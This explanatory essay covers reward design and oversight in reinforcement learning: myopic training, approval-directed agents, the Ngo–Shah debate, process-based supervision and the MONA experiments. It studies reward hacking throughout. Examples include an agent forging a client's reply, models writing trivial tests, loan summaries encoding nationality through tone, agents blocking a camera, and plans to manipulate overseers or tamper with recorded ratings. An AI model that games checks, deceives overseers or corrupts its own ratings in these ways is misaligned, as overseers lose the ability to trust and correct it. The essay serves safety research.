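Ngo's formula starts from a number for each action in each state, but some requirements don't come in that form. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study whether a designer with a task in mind can find a reward function that would make an agent carry it out. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of individual runs. For each kind, they find a task and an environment for which no Markov reward works.

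"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" includes the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Any direction will do, so there are four acceptable policies. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward gives these four policies a higher value than all the others.

To see why, suppose the email agent chooses only a greeting and then a sign-off, each either formal or casual, and the designer accepts any email in which the two match. When the agent chooses the sign-off, the state doesn't include the greeting. Let g_F and g_C be the rewards for a formal and a casual greeting, and let h_F and h_C be the discounted rewards for a formal and a casual sign-off.

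- The matching emails earn g_F + h_F and g_C + h_C.
- The mismatched emails earn g_F + h_C and g_C + h_F.

The two matching emails and the two mismatched ones earn the same total, g_F + g_C + h_F + h_C, so the matching emails can't both earn more than the mismatched ones. An overseer's approvals have the same problem if the overseer rates each choice without knowing the other. This limit again depends on how the state is described. If the state records the greeting, the designer can reward a sign-off that matches it.

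The difficulty arises when a designer wants to specify a set or ranking of policies. A designer who wants one particular policy can give 1 point for each action it prescribes and 0 for any other, which makes that policy the best in every state it reaches.

Whether a suitable reward function exists also depends on whether the acceptable policies must be equally good or only better than the rest. Suppose the designer accepts any email with at least one formal part. If all three acceptable combinations must be equally good, neither the greeting nor the sign-off can affect the return, so the fully casual email earns the same return. If they only have to be better than the fully casual email, a point for each formal part is enough. In their experiments, Abel and colleagues found many cases where a reward function could rank the acceptable policies above the rest but could not also make them equally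 good.

The experiments also suggest that such limits are common. For each setting, the team drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike, although the team warns that such trends may be specific to the environments it chose.

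Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function in a reasonable time, or reports that there isn't one. But Alice has to know the environment to use it. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single reward function that works in all of them. The results also assume that Bob ends up with the policy the reward favours, so they don't address whether he could learn it.

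*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) regards such counterexamples as incomplete because they don't give designers a general way to tell which tasks are affected. It works out exact conditions for three narrower classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a requirement that the agent always be able to undo its last step is modal, because the agent can meet it without ever undoing anything.

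### One lie now or five later

The difference between rating actions and adding up ratings is clearest when an action the designer wants to discourage would prevent more actions of the same kind. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 point each time the email agent lies and 3 points each time it reveals confidential information. Five complaints are about to arrive, and answering any of them truthfully would reveal confidential information. The agent can answer each complaint with a lie or with the truth. It can also avoid the complaints by falsely telling its manager that its inbox is full, which would send them to a colleague who is allowed to answer truthfully.

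With γ = 1, lying to the manager has an action value of −1. Telling the truth has a value of −5, because the agent loses no points at that step but will then lie in answer to all five complaints, since each lie loses fewer points than revealing the information would. The agent therefore lies to its manager. The penalty applies to acts, and every lie in the example is the agent's own. But when the agent compares its options now, its later lies are among the consequences of telling the truth, and they enter the return just as replies from correspondents do.

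Some people will think this is the right choice, since one lie is better than five. Others will think the agent should not lie now merely to avoid lying later. A designer who takes the second view can't get that behavior with a fixed penalty per lie and a sum of rewards that reaches far into the future.

A larger penalty has only a limited effect. At 10 points per lie, the agent would rather reveal the information, losing 15 points in all, than lie about the complaints. But it would lose only 10 points by lying to the manager, so it still does that until the penalty exceeds 15. If the complaints left it no truthful option, no penalty would be large enough, because the agent would always lose five times as many points for five lies as for one.

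With γ = 0, the agent compares a penalty of 1 for lying to its manager with a penalty of 0 for telling the truth, and tells the truth. It then lies five times, because at each complaint a lie still carries the smaller penalty. (With one complaint per step, the agent tells its manager the truth when the discount factor is below about 0.51.) Myopic training stops the agent from telling one lie to avoid five, but it leads to more lies in total. It also makes the agent ignore all other later effects, such as the replies to emails.

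A hard constraint, by contrast, removes lying from the agent's options whatever the return. The agent tells its manager the truth and then reveals the information five times, for a total penalty of 15. If a complaint left it no truthful option, it would have no permitted action, a kind of dilemma that Brown thinks consequentialism cannot accommodate. The constraint has to apply to each act, whereas the constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical treatment of constraints, usually limits an expected total. If the designer allowed one lie in total, the agent would use it on the manager, since that gets rid of all five complaints.

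The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which most people think that Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Consequentializers usually explain this by letting each person's ranking of outcomes give special weight to that person's own acts. That doesn't help with the email agent, because all six possible lies are its own. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how a consequentialist could restate an absolute rule against lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But if the later lies are unavoidable, one lie and five lies are both infinitely bad, so the comparison doesn't settle which is worse. Ranking outcomes first by the number of the agent's own lies would favour lying to the manager. To rule out that lie, the ranking also has to depend on time, so that at each moment the agent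 counts only the lie it could tell then.

Ngo's formula can express this in a sum of rewards. Suppose the overseer rates every lie at −1, revealing confidential information at −3, and telling the manager the truth at 0. With γ = 1, telling the manager the truth earns 0 − (−1) = +1, because the best rating available at the first complaint is −1. The lies about the first four complaints each earn −1 − (−1) = 0, and the lie about the fifth earns −1. The total is 0, which is higher than the −1 for lying to the manager, so the agent tells the truth.

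This would be a strange reward for outcomes, because it gives the agent a point for reaching a state where its best option is to lie. The point offsets the later lies in advance, so they don't count against telling the truth now. A designer would arrive at this reward only by starting from a rating of actions.

A designer may want the agent to take later replies into account without telling one lie to avoid others. The overseer can then rate each action by the replies it is likely to bring, and subtract a point only if the action itself is a lie. With γ = 0, the agent will still Check its emails, and it won't lie to its manager to avoid later lies. The learning algorithm no longer works out which replies an action will bring, so the overseer has to predict them or wait to see them.

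## Rating an action before or after its effects are seen

An overseer can rate an agent's email before it is sent or after the reply arrives. Waiting lets the overseer see the result instead of predicting it. But then anything the agent does that affects the result, honest or not, can change the rating.

### Taking the action the overseer would rate highest

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano proposes an agent, Arthur, that relies entirely on the ratings of an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each option after thinking about it at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents. Arthur can also make a decision in a second by predicting how Hugh would rate the options after hours of thought.

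Unlike an agent whose goal is to win at chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, which may not be the best move. If Arthur finds a winning sacrifice that Hugh would still call a blunder after long thought, Arthur won't play it. Arthur also won't play a move if Hugh would see its point but Arthur can't tell that he would. Christiano concludes that Arthur's decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could manage. He suggests ways to strengthen Hugh, such as giving him assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. Hugh could also rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final moves.

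Despite this limit, Christiano expects mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, will do careless work, and someone will soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a badly specified goal would have a reason to hide the problem. Arthur would hide a mistake only if Hugh approved of actions that conceal it.

Christiano later grouped this proposal with others under the name "act-based agents". These agents serve the user's preferences about what to do next, for example by doing what the user would approve of or would do. Arbital's *Act based agents* argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user would not approve of being killed. The drawback is that such agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano thinks users can keep up with help from other AI systems, and he doesn't mind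 if a person needs days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds.

Christiano also admits that the boundary of the family is unclear. A chess player may prefer to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for a research team and to live a fulfilling life. Each preference concerns something further in the future than the one before, and he doesn't know at what point small errors become dangerous.

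Approval-directed agents take consequences into account, because Hugh is supposed to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences. Their choices depend on how he assigns those ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to the other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for stopping, so it crosses.

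Hugh can avoid this by rating crossing highly only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for stopping and −100 for a collapse. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99·1 + 0.01·(−100) = −0.01, so Arthur stops.

In one version of the proposal, Hugh can enter his ratings long after the action, and Arthur learns to predict them. Christiano says that Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, but also notes that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now.

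### Who forecasts and who assigns the credit

With foresight rating and myopic training, the overseer rates Send at 4 and Check at 7 before any reply arrives, and the algorithm reinforces each action according to its own rating. This requires the overseer to know what replies to expect, but the algorithm never has to connect a reply to the email that prompted it.

With hindsight rating and myopic training, the overseer waits for the replies, then rates each action separately. Richard Ngo calls this "semi-myopia". The overseer might rate Send at 10 after a good reply and at −2 after a bad one. This overseer doesn't have to forecast the reply but still has to decide which of the agent's actions deserve credit for it. That is easy with one email and one reply, but much harder after a month of correspondence.

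With ordinary reward and automatic credit assignment, the overseer only has to recognise a good reply. In Ngo's example, which also involves an email, the overseer can give the email itself a reward of 0 and then reward the reply when it comes. The algorithm passes the credit back to the email.

Ngo says that in the first version of his argument he confused when the rating is given with who assigns the credit. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use any rewards until a run is over. An overseer who is willing to wait before giving rewards could therefore do the same with approvals. Shah thinks a fair comparison should give the overseer the same information in both cases.

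### Forging a reply

Suppose the email agent has a third option, Forge, in which it writes an enthusiastic reply and files it in the inbox under the client's name. The recorded reply is rated +20, but the action is really worth −50, because the client never agreed to anything and will leave when they find out. Send and Check are still worth 4 and 7.

| Arrangement | Basis of the score | Score for Forge | Highest-scoring action |
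|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight rating by an overseer who recognises the forgery | Likely effect on the client | −50 | Check |
| Foresight rating by an overseer who forecasts what the inbox will show | Expected reply on record | +20 | Forge |
| Hindsight rating by an overseer who trusts the inbox | Reply on record | +20 | Forge |
| Hindsight rating by an overseer who phones the client | The client's account | −50 | Check |
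| Ordinary reward for the recorded reply | Reply on record | +20 | Forge |

Ordinary reward reinforces Forge once the agent has tried it. Hindsight rating also reinforces it if the overseer trusts the inbox. Myopic training makes no difference under hindsight rating, because the forged reply has already raised the rating of the action that produced it.

A foresight overseer rates Forge before the forged reply exists. This helps only if the overseer understands the proposal. If the agent describes it as "restore the client's missing reply" and the overseer believes this, the overseer could rate it +20. An overseer who knows exactly what the inbox will show, but not how the reply will get there, makes the same mistake.

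Seeing more of an action's effects can also correct an error. If the client discovers the forgery before the episode ends and the record then shows a loss of 70, the return falls to 20 − 70 = −50, and ordinary reward discourages Forge. A foresight overseer who misunderstood the proposal would still approve it.

Myopic training offers more protection when a forgery takes several steps. Suppose the agent can Forge only after asking for access to the mail server, which takes time and loses the agent 1 point. Under ordinary reward with γ = 1, asking for access is worth −1 + 20 = 19, so the agent learns to ask. A foresight overseer who expects the agent to Check the email afterwards rates the request at −1 + 7 = 6. The agent therefore Checks at once instead of asking for access, even if the overseer would have approved the forgery later.

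But if the overseer predicts the enthusiastic reply and takes it for a real one, they will rate the request 19. A hindsight overseer who reads the whole run and trusts the inbox will also rate it 19.

### Small errors in rewards and approvals

In 2020 Ngo argued that myopic training has large drawbacks and no clear safety benefits, and Shah defended it. Shah's main argument is that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic policy the best one, while small errors in approval rarely do. Since power helps with most goals, an agent with a slightly wrong reward has reason to seek power, even against people's wishes. Approval would have the same effect only if the overseer approved of the steps leading to it.

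Shah gives the example of a boat in a racing game that learned to go in circles because this earned points. A person rating each action would not have approved of circling. He accepts that a person giving rewards during the game would probably have prevented it too. He then claims that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

Ngo doubts this holds for approvals that could train a capable agent. If a simple reward gives points for collecting berries, the agent has reason to acquire whatever helps it collect more. A simple approval function that rates actions by how many berries they will yield teaches the agent the same thing. Many approval functions that don't forecast berries are harmless, but they won't teach an agent how to find berries. Shah answers that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. Ngo replies that an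 overseer who notices this could also subtract reward for it.

This narrows the dispute to errors the overseer doesn't notice. If these errors are isolated, Shah's argument is strong, because a myopic agent won't seek out the situations where they occur. But Ngo objects to measuring an error by the number of situations it affects. A single flaw in how the overseer forms judgements, such as trusting whatever the inbox shows, can raise the ratings of every step in a plan.

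They also differed over agents that interfere with the training software. Ngo accepts that ordinary training gives an agent more reason to plan such interference than myopic training does. But he thinks this will rarely matter, because an agent is very unlikely to stumble on a way to interfere if engineers take basic precautions. In his view, an agent that managed it would already have been trying to, and the important task is to prevent that intention from forming. This argument doesn't cover manipulation of people, because an agent can discover how to do that gradually and training can then reinforce it. Ngo finds the case for myopic training more persuasive there, but thinks a capable myopic agent would have the same problem.

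### What the overseer has to foresee

Ngo uses AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level, to argue that actions are harder to rate before their effects are seen. AlphaGo's designers could reward it with a simple program that checks who won. To rate each move in advance, they would have needed to know how good it was before they had a system that could play that well. Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing how the audience reacts, or an idea for a company after someone has tried it.

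Shah replies that someone has to forecast long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to rate one action. He would rather leave the forecasting to the overseer, perhaps with the agent's help, because we can't yet trust an agent to choose actions according to what we think is good. Ngo agrees that plans lasting years or decades require forecasts. But he expects many effects to appear within minutes, and thinks an agent in use could be rewarded a week or a month later for what its actions led to. He also expects most training to take place in simulations, where effects are easy to observe.

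Shah suggested that a myopic overseer could also wait for the results, but Ngo answered that this gives up the protection. If the agent persuades the overseer over many actions that the situation it has reached is wonderful, the overseer will look back and approve of all those actions, just as ordinary training would reinforce them after a high final reward. Shah then proposed rating the actions before the agent has had time to complete such a plan.

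Ngo doesn't think an early cutoff is enough. He imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, with an overseer rating each paragraph as it appears. The agent plans a novel that will sell well and also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge how promising the opening paragraph is, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. The overseer imagines the propaganda, is slightly persuaded by it and rates the opening slightly higher. Training then reinforces the plan to manipulate the overseer, even though the agent hasn't written any of the propaganda yet.

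The overseer might predict that there will be propaganda without working out its content. Ngo replies that the propaganda could help the book sell, so the overseer would need to know it well enough to judge its effect on readers. He also thinks a forecast too vague to persuade the overseer is unlikely to be detailed enough for training, because useful plans often depend on small details. To train an agent to build a rocket, the overseer would need to know months in advance which nuts and bolts it requires, and engineering usually requires more precision than persuasion does.

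This argument's weakest step is arguably the one from predicting propaganda to believing it. An overseer who predicts that a chapter will make readers friendlier to AI has a reason for suspicion that ordinary readers lack. Ngo's example shows that foresight doesn't rule out manipulation, but not how often an argument persuades someone who predicted its effect.

### Whether people can rate actions without forecasting

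Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that their main disagreement was over whether people can rate actions without estimating how good the consequences are. Ngo thinks people naturally judge outcomes, so an overseer of a capable agent would predict what an action leads to and evaluate that. In that case, it would be simpler to watch what happens.

Shah thinks people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubts they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. Similarly, an overseer could reject Forge because it is a forgery, without forecasting any replies. A misleading inbox would then not affect the rating. But a rule against forgery isn't enough to decide whether Check is better than Send. The overseer also needs either a forecast or a habit learned from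 seeing how earlier emails turned out.

Shah's position also depends on the overseer being more capable than the agent. He hopes to do this with iterated amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer, or with debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides. The agent could then be more capable than any person but less capable than the combined overseer. Shah accepts that if the agent were more capable than the overseer, the ratings would probably have to rely on consequences, and he wouldn't expect myopic training to do much better than ordinary training. Ngo was also thinking of a more capable overseer, and said the answer would depend on what actually happens during amplification.

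Both accept that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking, since planning ahead can help an agent find actions the overseer rates highly. This doesn't defeat Shah's argument, because he thinks the benefit of myopic training comes from what the ratings encourage.

### Many judgements and one plan

In the same discussion, Alex Turner compared two hypothetical agents. One maximises a measure of how much fun Turner has, and the other takes the actions Turner thinks will lead to a fun adventure. If the measure is imperfect, the first agent could score well by taking over the world. The second would do so only if a long series of partly independent judgements all favoured steps of the same dangerous plan.

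Suppose the plan has 20 steps and the overseer has an even chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the overseer approves every step is ½²⁰, or less than one in a million. If all 20 approvals follow from one mistaken belief, which the overseer has an even chance of holding, that chance is one half.

Ngo thinks the judgements are not independent, since the overseer judges every action by whether it will lead to a fun adventure. Turner also distinguished deceiving an overseer from gaining power, and suspected that approval might encourage short-term manipulation without long-term power-seeking. Ngo replied that power helps an agent reach valuable states, so an overseer who forecasts well will tend to approve of actions that gain it. Turner's argument is therefore strongest when the overseer judges different actions on largely unrelated grounds.

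Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, proposed an exception to Ngo's argument about manipulation. In imitative amplification, the overseer produces its own answer, and training moves the agent's answer closer to it. Nobody rates the agent's answer, so the agent gains nothing by making it persuasive. If the overseer would Check the email, training pushes the agent away from Forge, no matter how good the forged reply looks. Ngo called this a reasonable point but did not expect such training to keep up with other methods.

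The exception also depends on whom the agent imitates. Abram Demski, another participant, noted that training an agent step by step to copy a Q-learning agent is not significantly different from Q-learning itself. Similarly, an agent that accurately copies a forger will Forge, even though no reply affects its training.

### Auditing proposals before anyone carries them out

In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) describes a form of foresight rating that he calls process-based. The developer asks an AI system for a plan that looks good to people, instead of asking it to achieve something. The reward depends on whether the plan makes sense to them, not on how well it turns out. The system can get a higher reward dishonestly only by misleading the person who reads the plan, because interfering with events in the outside world would not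 raise its reward.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by the research organisation Ought, uses "process-based" in another sense, for systems that break tasks into steps people can understand and supervise directly. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, explains in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that Karnofsky's proposal does not limit hidden reasoning in a similar way, though he first thought it did. Under the proposal, the system may think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose an email, provided that it had no access to the internet or to people during those hours.

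As Byrnes describes it, the system thinks in isolation until it proposes a step in the outside world. Usually a simple program then carries out the step, but in a small share of cases an auditor rates the proposal before anyone acts on it. This rating is the only training signal, and it applies only to the system's thinking since the previous step. Credit can therefore pass back through five hours of thinking, but not through a period in which someone sent an email and got a reply.

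Byrnes thinks the method solves the problem it is meant for. If a system gains a little influence unnoticed, does better at its task as a result and is rewarded, training will encourage bolder attempts. If every rating comes before the proposed step, the gains from such influence can't feed back into training. Training will still encourage proposals that look better than they are, and explanations may gradually turn into disinformation wherever auditors can't check them. Karnofsky argues that this tendency is much less dangerous than seeking power in the world, and Byrnes tentatively agrees.

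The method doesn't determine the trained system's goals. An auditor cares about what a proposal will lead to, so predicting its consequences helps the system predict the auditor's rating. Byrnes expects that a sufficiently capable system could come to care about the future for its own sake, and might act on this in a situation unlike any in training, when it would be too late for corrections.

His stronger doubt is whether such a system could get much done. He compares it to someone writing an email who is certain that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then read the email at the Pearly Gates and send them to heaven or hell. The writer cares whether anyone will receive the email only to the extent that the boss will think about it, whereas even a lazy employee expects to deal with the reply.

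The auditor therefore needs to know almost as much about the project as the system does. Byrnes imagines a system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but to encourage such questions, the auditor has to be able to pick the useful one out of thousands or even a million similar-looking ones. Byrnes thinks this could require the auditor to redo much of the project.

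Requests for information are especially hard to audit. Suppose a system proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can judge whether the purchase would help someone in the system's position, but can't observe whether the system is unsure. The system may already be able to calculate the limit, or may be confused about something the auditor would never think of. Training therefore favours requests that seem informative to the auditor over requests for what the system needs.

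Byrnes assumes that future systems will learn mostly by reinforcement, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. When he made the argument, he thought the method might have no downside for the systems of the time, or might even help them. He also worries that his objections have good replies he hasn't found.

He returns to AlphaGo to show what a system might lose. Its 37th move in a famous game is a standard example of a strong move made for reasons people couldn't follow, and expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing it. An auditor relying on ordinary expert judgement would probably have given the move a low rating. With more time and help from computers, the auditor might have recognised the move's strength, but would have needed a program about as good at Go as AlphaGo.

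## Experiments that train on forecasts of an action's effects

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines myopic training with foresight rating and compares the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where the approval is the foresight rating. Shah, who had debated Ngo about five years earlier, was the senior author.

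The Google DeepMind team wants to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. MONA targets only multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, such as asking for access to the mail server and then forging a reply.

### Cutting off later rewards

An ordinary agent learns to maximise the return. A MONA agent learns to take the action that maximises

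r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Their sum corresponds to the approval M(s, a) in Ngo's formula, and the agent maximises this sum with γ = 0.

To train a network this way, the team cuts each recorded run into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's estimate to each step's reward and applies an ordinary policy gradient update. The update weights each action by this sum instead of by the return from that step onward. A high reward at the second step makes the second action more likely, but it isn't used in the update for the first action, even if the first action made the reward possible.

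Farquhar and colleagues prove a matching result with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. Such paths run through every later state and reward for an ordinary agent, but end at the current step for a MONA agent. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is proposing, because a path still runs through the overseer's approval of that action.

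How well a MONA agent can do depends on the forecasts. If r^A is the value of the next state under the best policy, the immediate reward plus r^A equals Q* and the agent is optimal. The forecasts can also come from a mediocre expert. Suppose one always Sends emails unchecked, but correctly expects 4 from an unchecked email and 8 from a checked one. An agent that imitates the expert earns 4. A MONA agent compares 0 + 4 with −1 + 8, Checks the email and earns 7. The team proves that when the approvals are the expert's own values, MONA does at least as well as imitation, measured by the reward in use.

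### Writing tests and then code

In the first of the team's three settings, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solves a programming problem in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and a fixed copy of the model rates them for validity and correctness. The model being trained then writes code, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes. It is meant to write varied tests and code that solves the problem, but it can also write correct tests that are so easy that bad code passes them.

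The rating for the tests counts one tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.8, and the agent's code passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn a total of 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and easy tests earn 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, so training favours easy tests. MONA updates the first step using only the weighted ratings, 0.09 and 0.08, and so favours thorough tests.

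The team trained each kind of agent ten times, using the same ratings for both. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents wrote trivial tests and incorrect code that passed them. They earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on good tests that the team had held back. The MONA agents also tried easy tests during training but didn't settle on them, and their code kept improving. The model already solved such problems well, so the team had to weaken the starting agent by telling the model to be a bad programmer.

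Cutting off the later reward removes the agent's reason to prefer easy tests, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid them. Daniel Filan raised this in an interview with David Lindner, a member of the team. If the rater scored easy and thorough tests equally, the result would depend on which kind the model already tended to write. Lindner replied that the rater was told to judge correctness but probably also slightly preferred fuller tests, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agents didn't write easy ones. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

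Lindner thinks the rater is a reasonable model of a person, who would find it odd to see the same test repeatedly without knowing its purpose. He expects the first step of a hack to usually look strange, and so to get a somewhat lower rating than honest work, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack. But this is an assumption about overseers, and the coding task tests it with only one rater.

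### Summarising loan applications

In the second setting, the same model assesses invented loan applications. It first summarises an application, and a monitor, also a language model, subtracts up to 1 point for references to the applicant's nationality. The agent then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the loan. It earns +1 if its decision matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The team made the labels agree with nationality every time and with the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality, as the designers want, can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

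Over five runs each, the MONA agents scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher. The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 for both, so the penalty did not distinguish them. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. To confirm this, the team changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' did not.

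The monitor seems to have had little effect. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agents still hid the nationality. The team suspects that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The MONA agents' behaviour in this task is therefore probably due more to the missing later reward than to any foresight in the ratings. Penalising mentions of nationality also barely counts as forecasting.

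### Rating a summary by the decision it leads to

The team also tried a form of hindsight rating on the loan task. The algorithm still trained the agent on one step at a time, but now a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality.

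Because the model is frozen, the agent can't develop a code with it, as it could with its own later self. But the agent can still influence how the frozen model decides, and myopic training reinforces whatever influence raises the rating. This supports Ngo's claim that an overseer who waits for results gives up much of the protection. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to reduce flattery, but the MONA team thinks it safer for overseers to rate actions using their own foresight and to deal with single-step faults such as flattery by other means.

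However, the two versions of the loan task differ in their criteria as well as their timing. The monitor looked only for references to nationality, while the hindsight rating used the biased labels. An overseer who waited for the decision and then asked whether it was fair would have had different information, like the overseer who phones the client after a forged reply. A forecaster could also bring the bias back. The team notes that traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without saying how the agent would get it.

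Ordinary training produced both kinds of influence. Early in training, a frozen model given the ordinary agents' summaries did almost as well as the agents themselves, so the summaries relied on habits that any copy of the model shared. Later the agents did better than the frozen model. By then they had learned to write summaries that they themselves could read more accurately.

### Pushing boxes past a camera

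The third setting is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going into the hole. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in both. An episode can last 50 steps, so this setting allows much longer plans than the two language-model tasks.

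The team calculated the approvals from a second reward, which gives +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They found the best policy for this reward and used its state values as the overseer's forecasts. These forecasts therefore already reflect that the second box is a mistake. The team also added random noise to the forecasts to simulate a less reliable overseer.

Agents learned to block the camera when they had longer horizons, but not when they looked only one step ahead. With noisier approvals, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking. Agents without any approvals also needed a longer horizon to push in a box, though they hacked less than agents with very noisy approvals. The range of safe horizons grew when blocking the camera took more boxes. A designer who doesn't know what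 the hack is can use this only to make a cautious guess at a horizon.

The team repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the team's released data. The ordinary agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agents hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. MONA also trained the hack out of a network that initially always blocked the camera, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

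### Approvals learned from examples

Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decrease as approvals depend more on outcomes. The safest overseer in their list asks whether an action would help the overseer finish the task alone, which limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. An overseer that relies more on outcomes finishes the task in a simulator, or lets the agent finish it there, and rates the result. The overseer that relies on them most watches the whole run in the real world and calculates the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning, which leaves none of MONA's protection.

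Heath, an independent researcher, set out to map this range in the camera setting. He repackaged the released code and added exact, noisy, deliberately wrong and learned versions of approval. For the learned version, he trained two simple classifiers on sampled actions, one to predict the probability of the intended behaviour and the other to predict the probability of the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. Training the second classifier requires examples of the hack, so a designer must already be able to recognise it, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

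Heath's best agent with learned approvals never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. Frequent hacking did not return with any of the learned approvals. Heath warns that this may not mean the agents are safe, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could produce competent agents or bring the hack back.

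Heath's results show how much the original result depended on forecasts from a policy that already solved the task. He didn't compare foresight with hindsight, because the learned approvals are still forecasts and he left approvals based on simulated outcomes for later work.

### What MONA leaves open

In the coding task, an agent can write thorough tests and then code that fits only those tests. MONA does not prevent this hack, because it takes a single step. Lindner told Filan that it sometimes happened and that a penalty for long code limited it. He argues that single-step hacks are easier to find, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate, which becomes harder as the agent can do more in one step.

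MONA can also make an agent less capable. The agent can learn strategies that an overseer recognises as good but couldn't have found, so it may still surpass people. But AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. In 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for existing systems, since people could still detect and correct most hacks.

Finally, a MONA agent may carry out a multi-step plan that its training never rewarded. If developers have given the model a character by other means, it may pursue hacks that follow from that character. An agent may also take the first step of a hack because it looks good for some other reason, and then find that it can complete the rest. The team considers this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but it prevents a general proof that shorter horizons are safer.

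The researchers also built a setting, left out of the main results, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so MONA had no hack to prevent. Multi-step hacks were therefore not easy to produce, even in an environment built for them.

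### Actions that corrupt their own rating

An action can also change the rating that the training process records for it. Before MONA, a DeepMind team that included Ngo worked on this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from myopic training on approvals, which doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that sending an email triggers a software fault that adds 20 to the next rating the system records. The overseer rates Send at 4 and Check at 7, but the system records 24 for Send, so the agent learns to choose Send.

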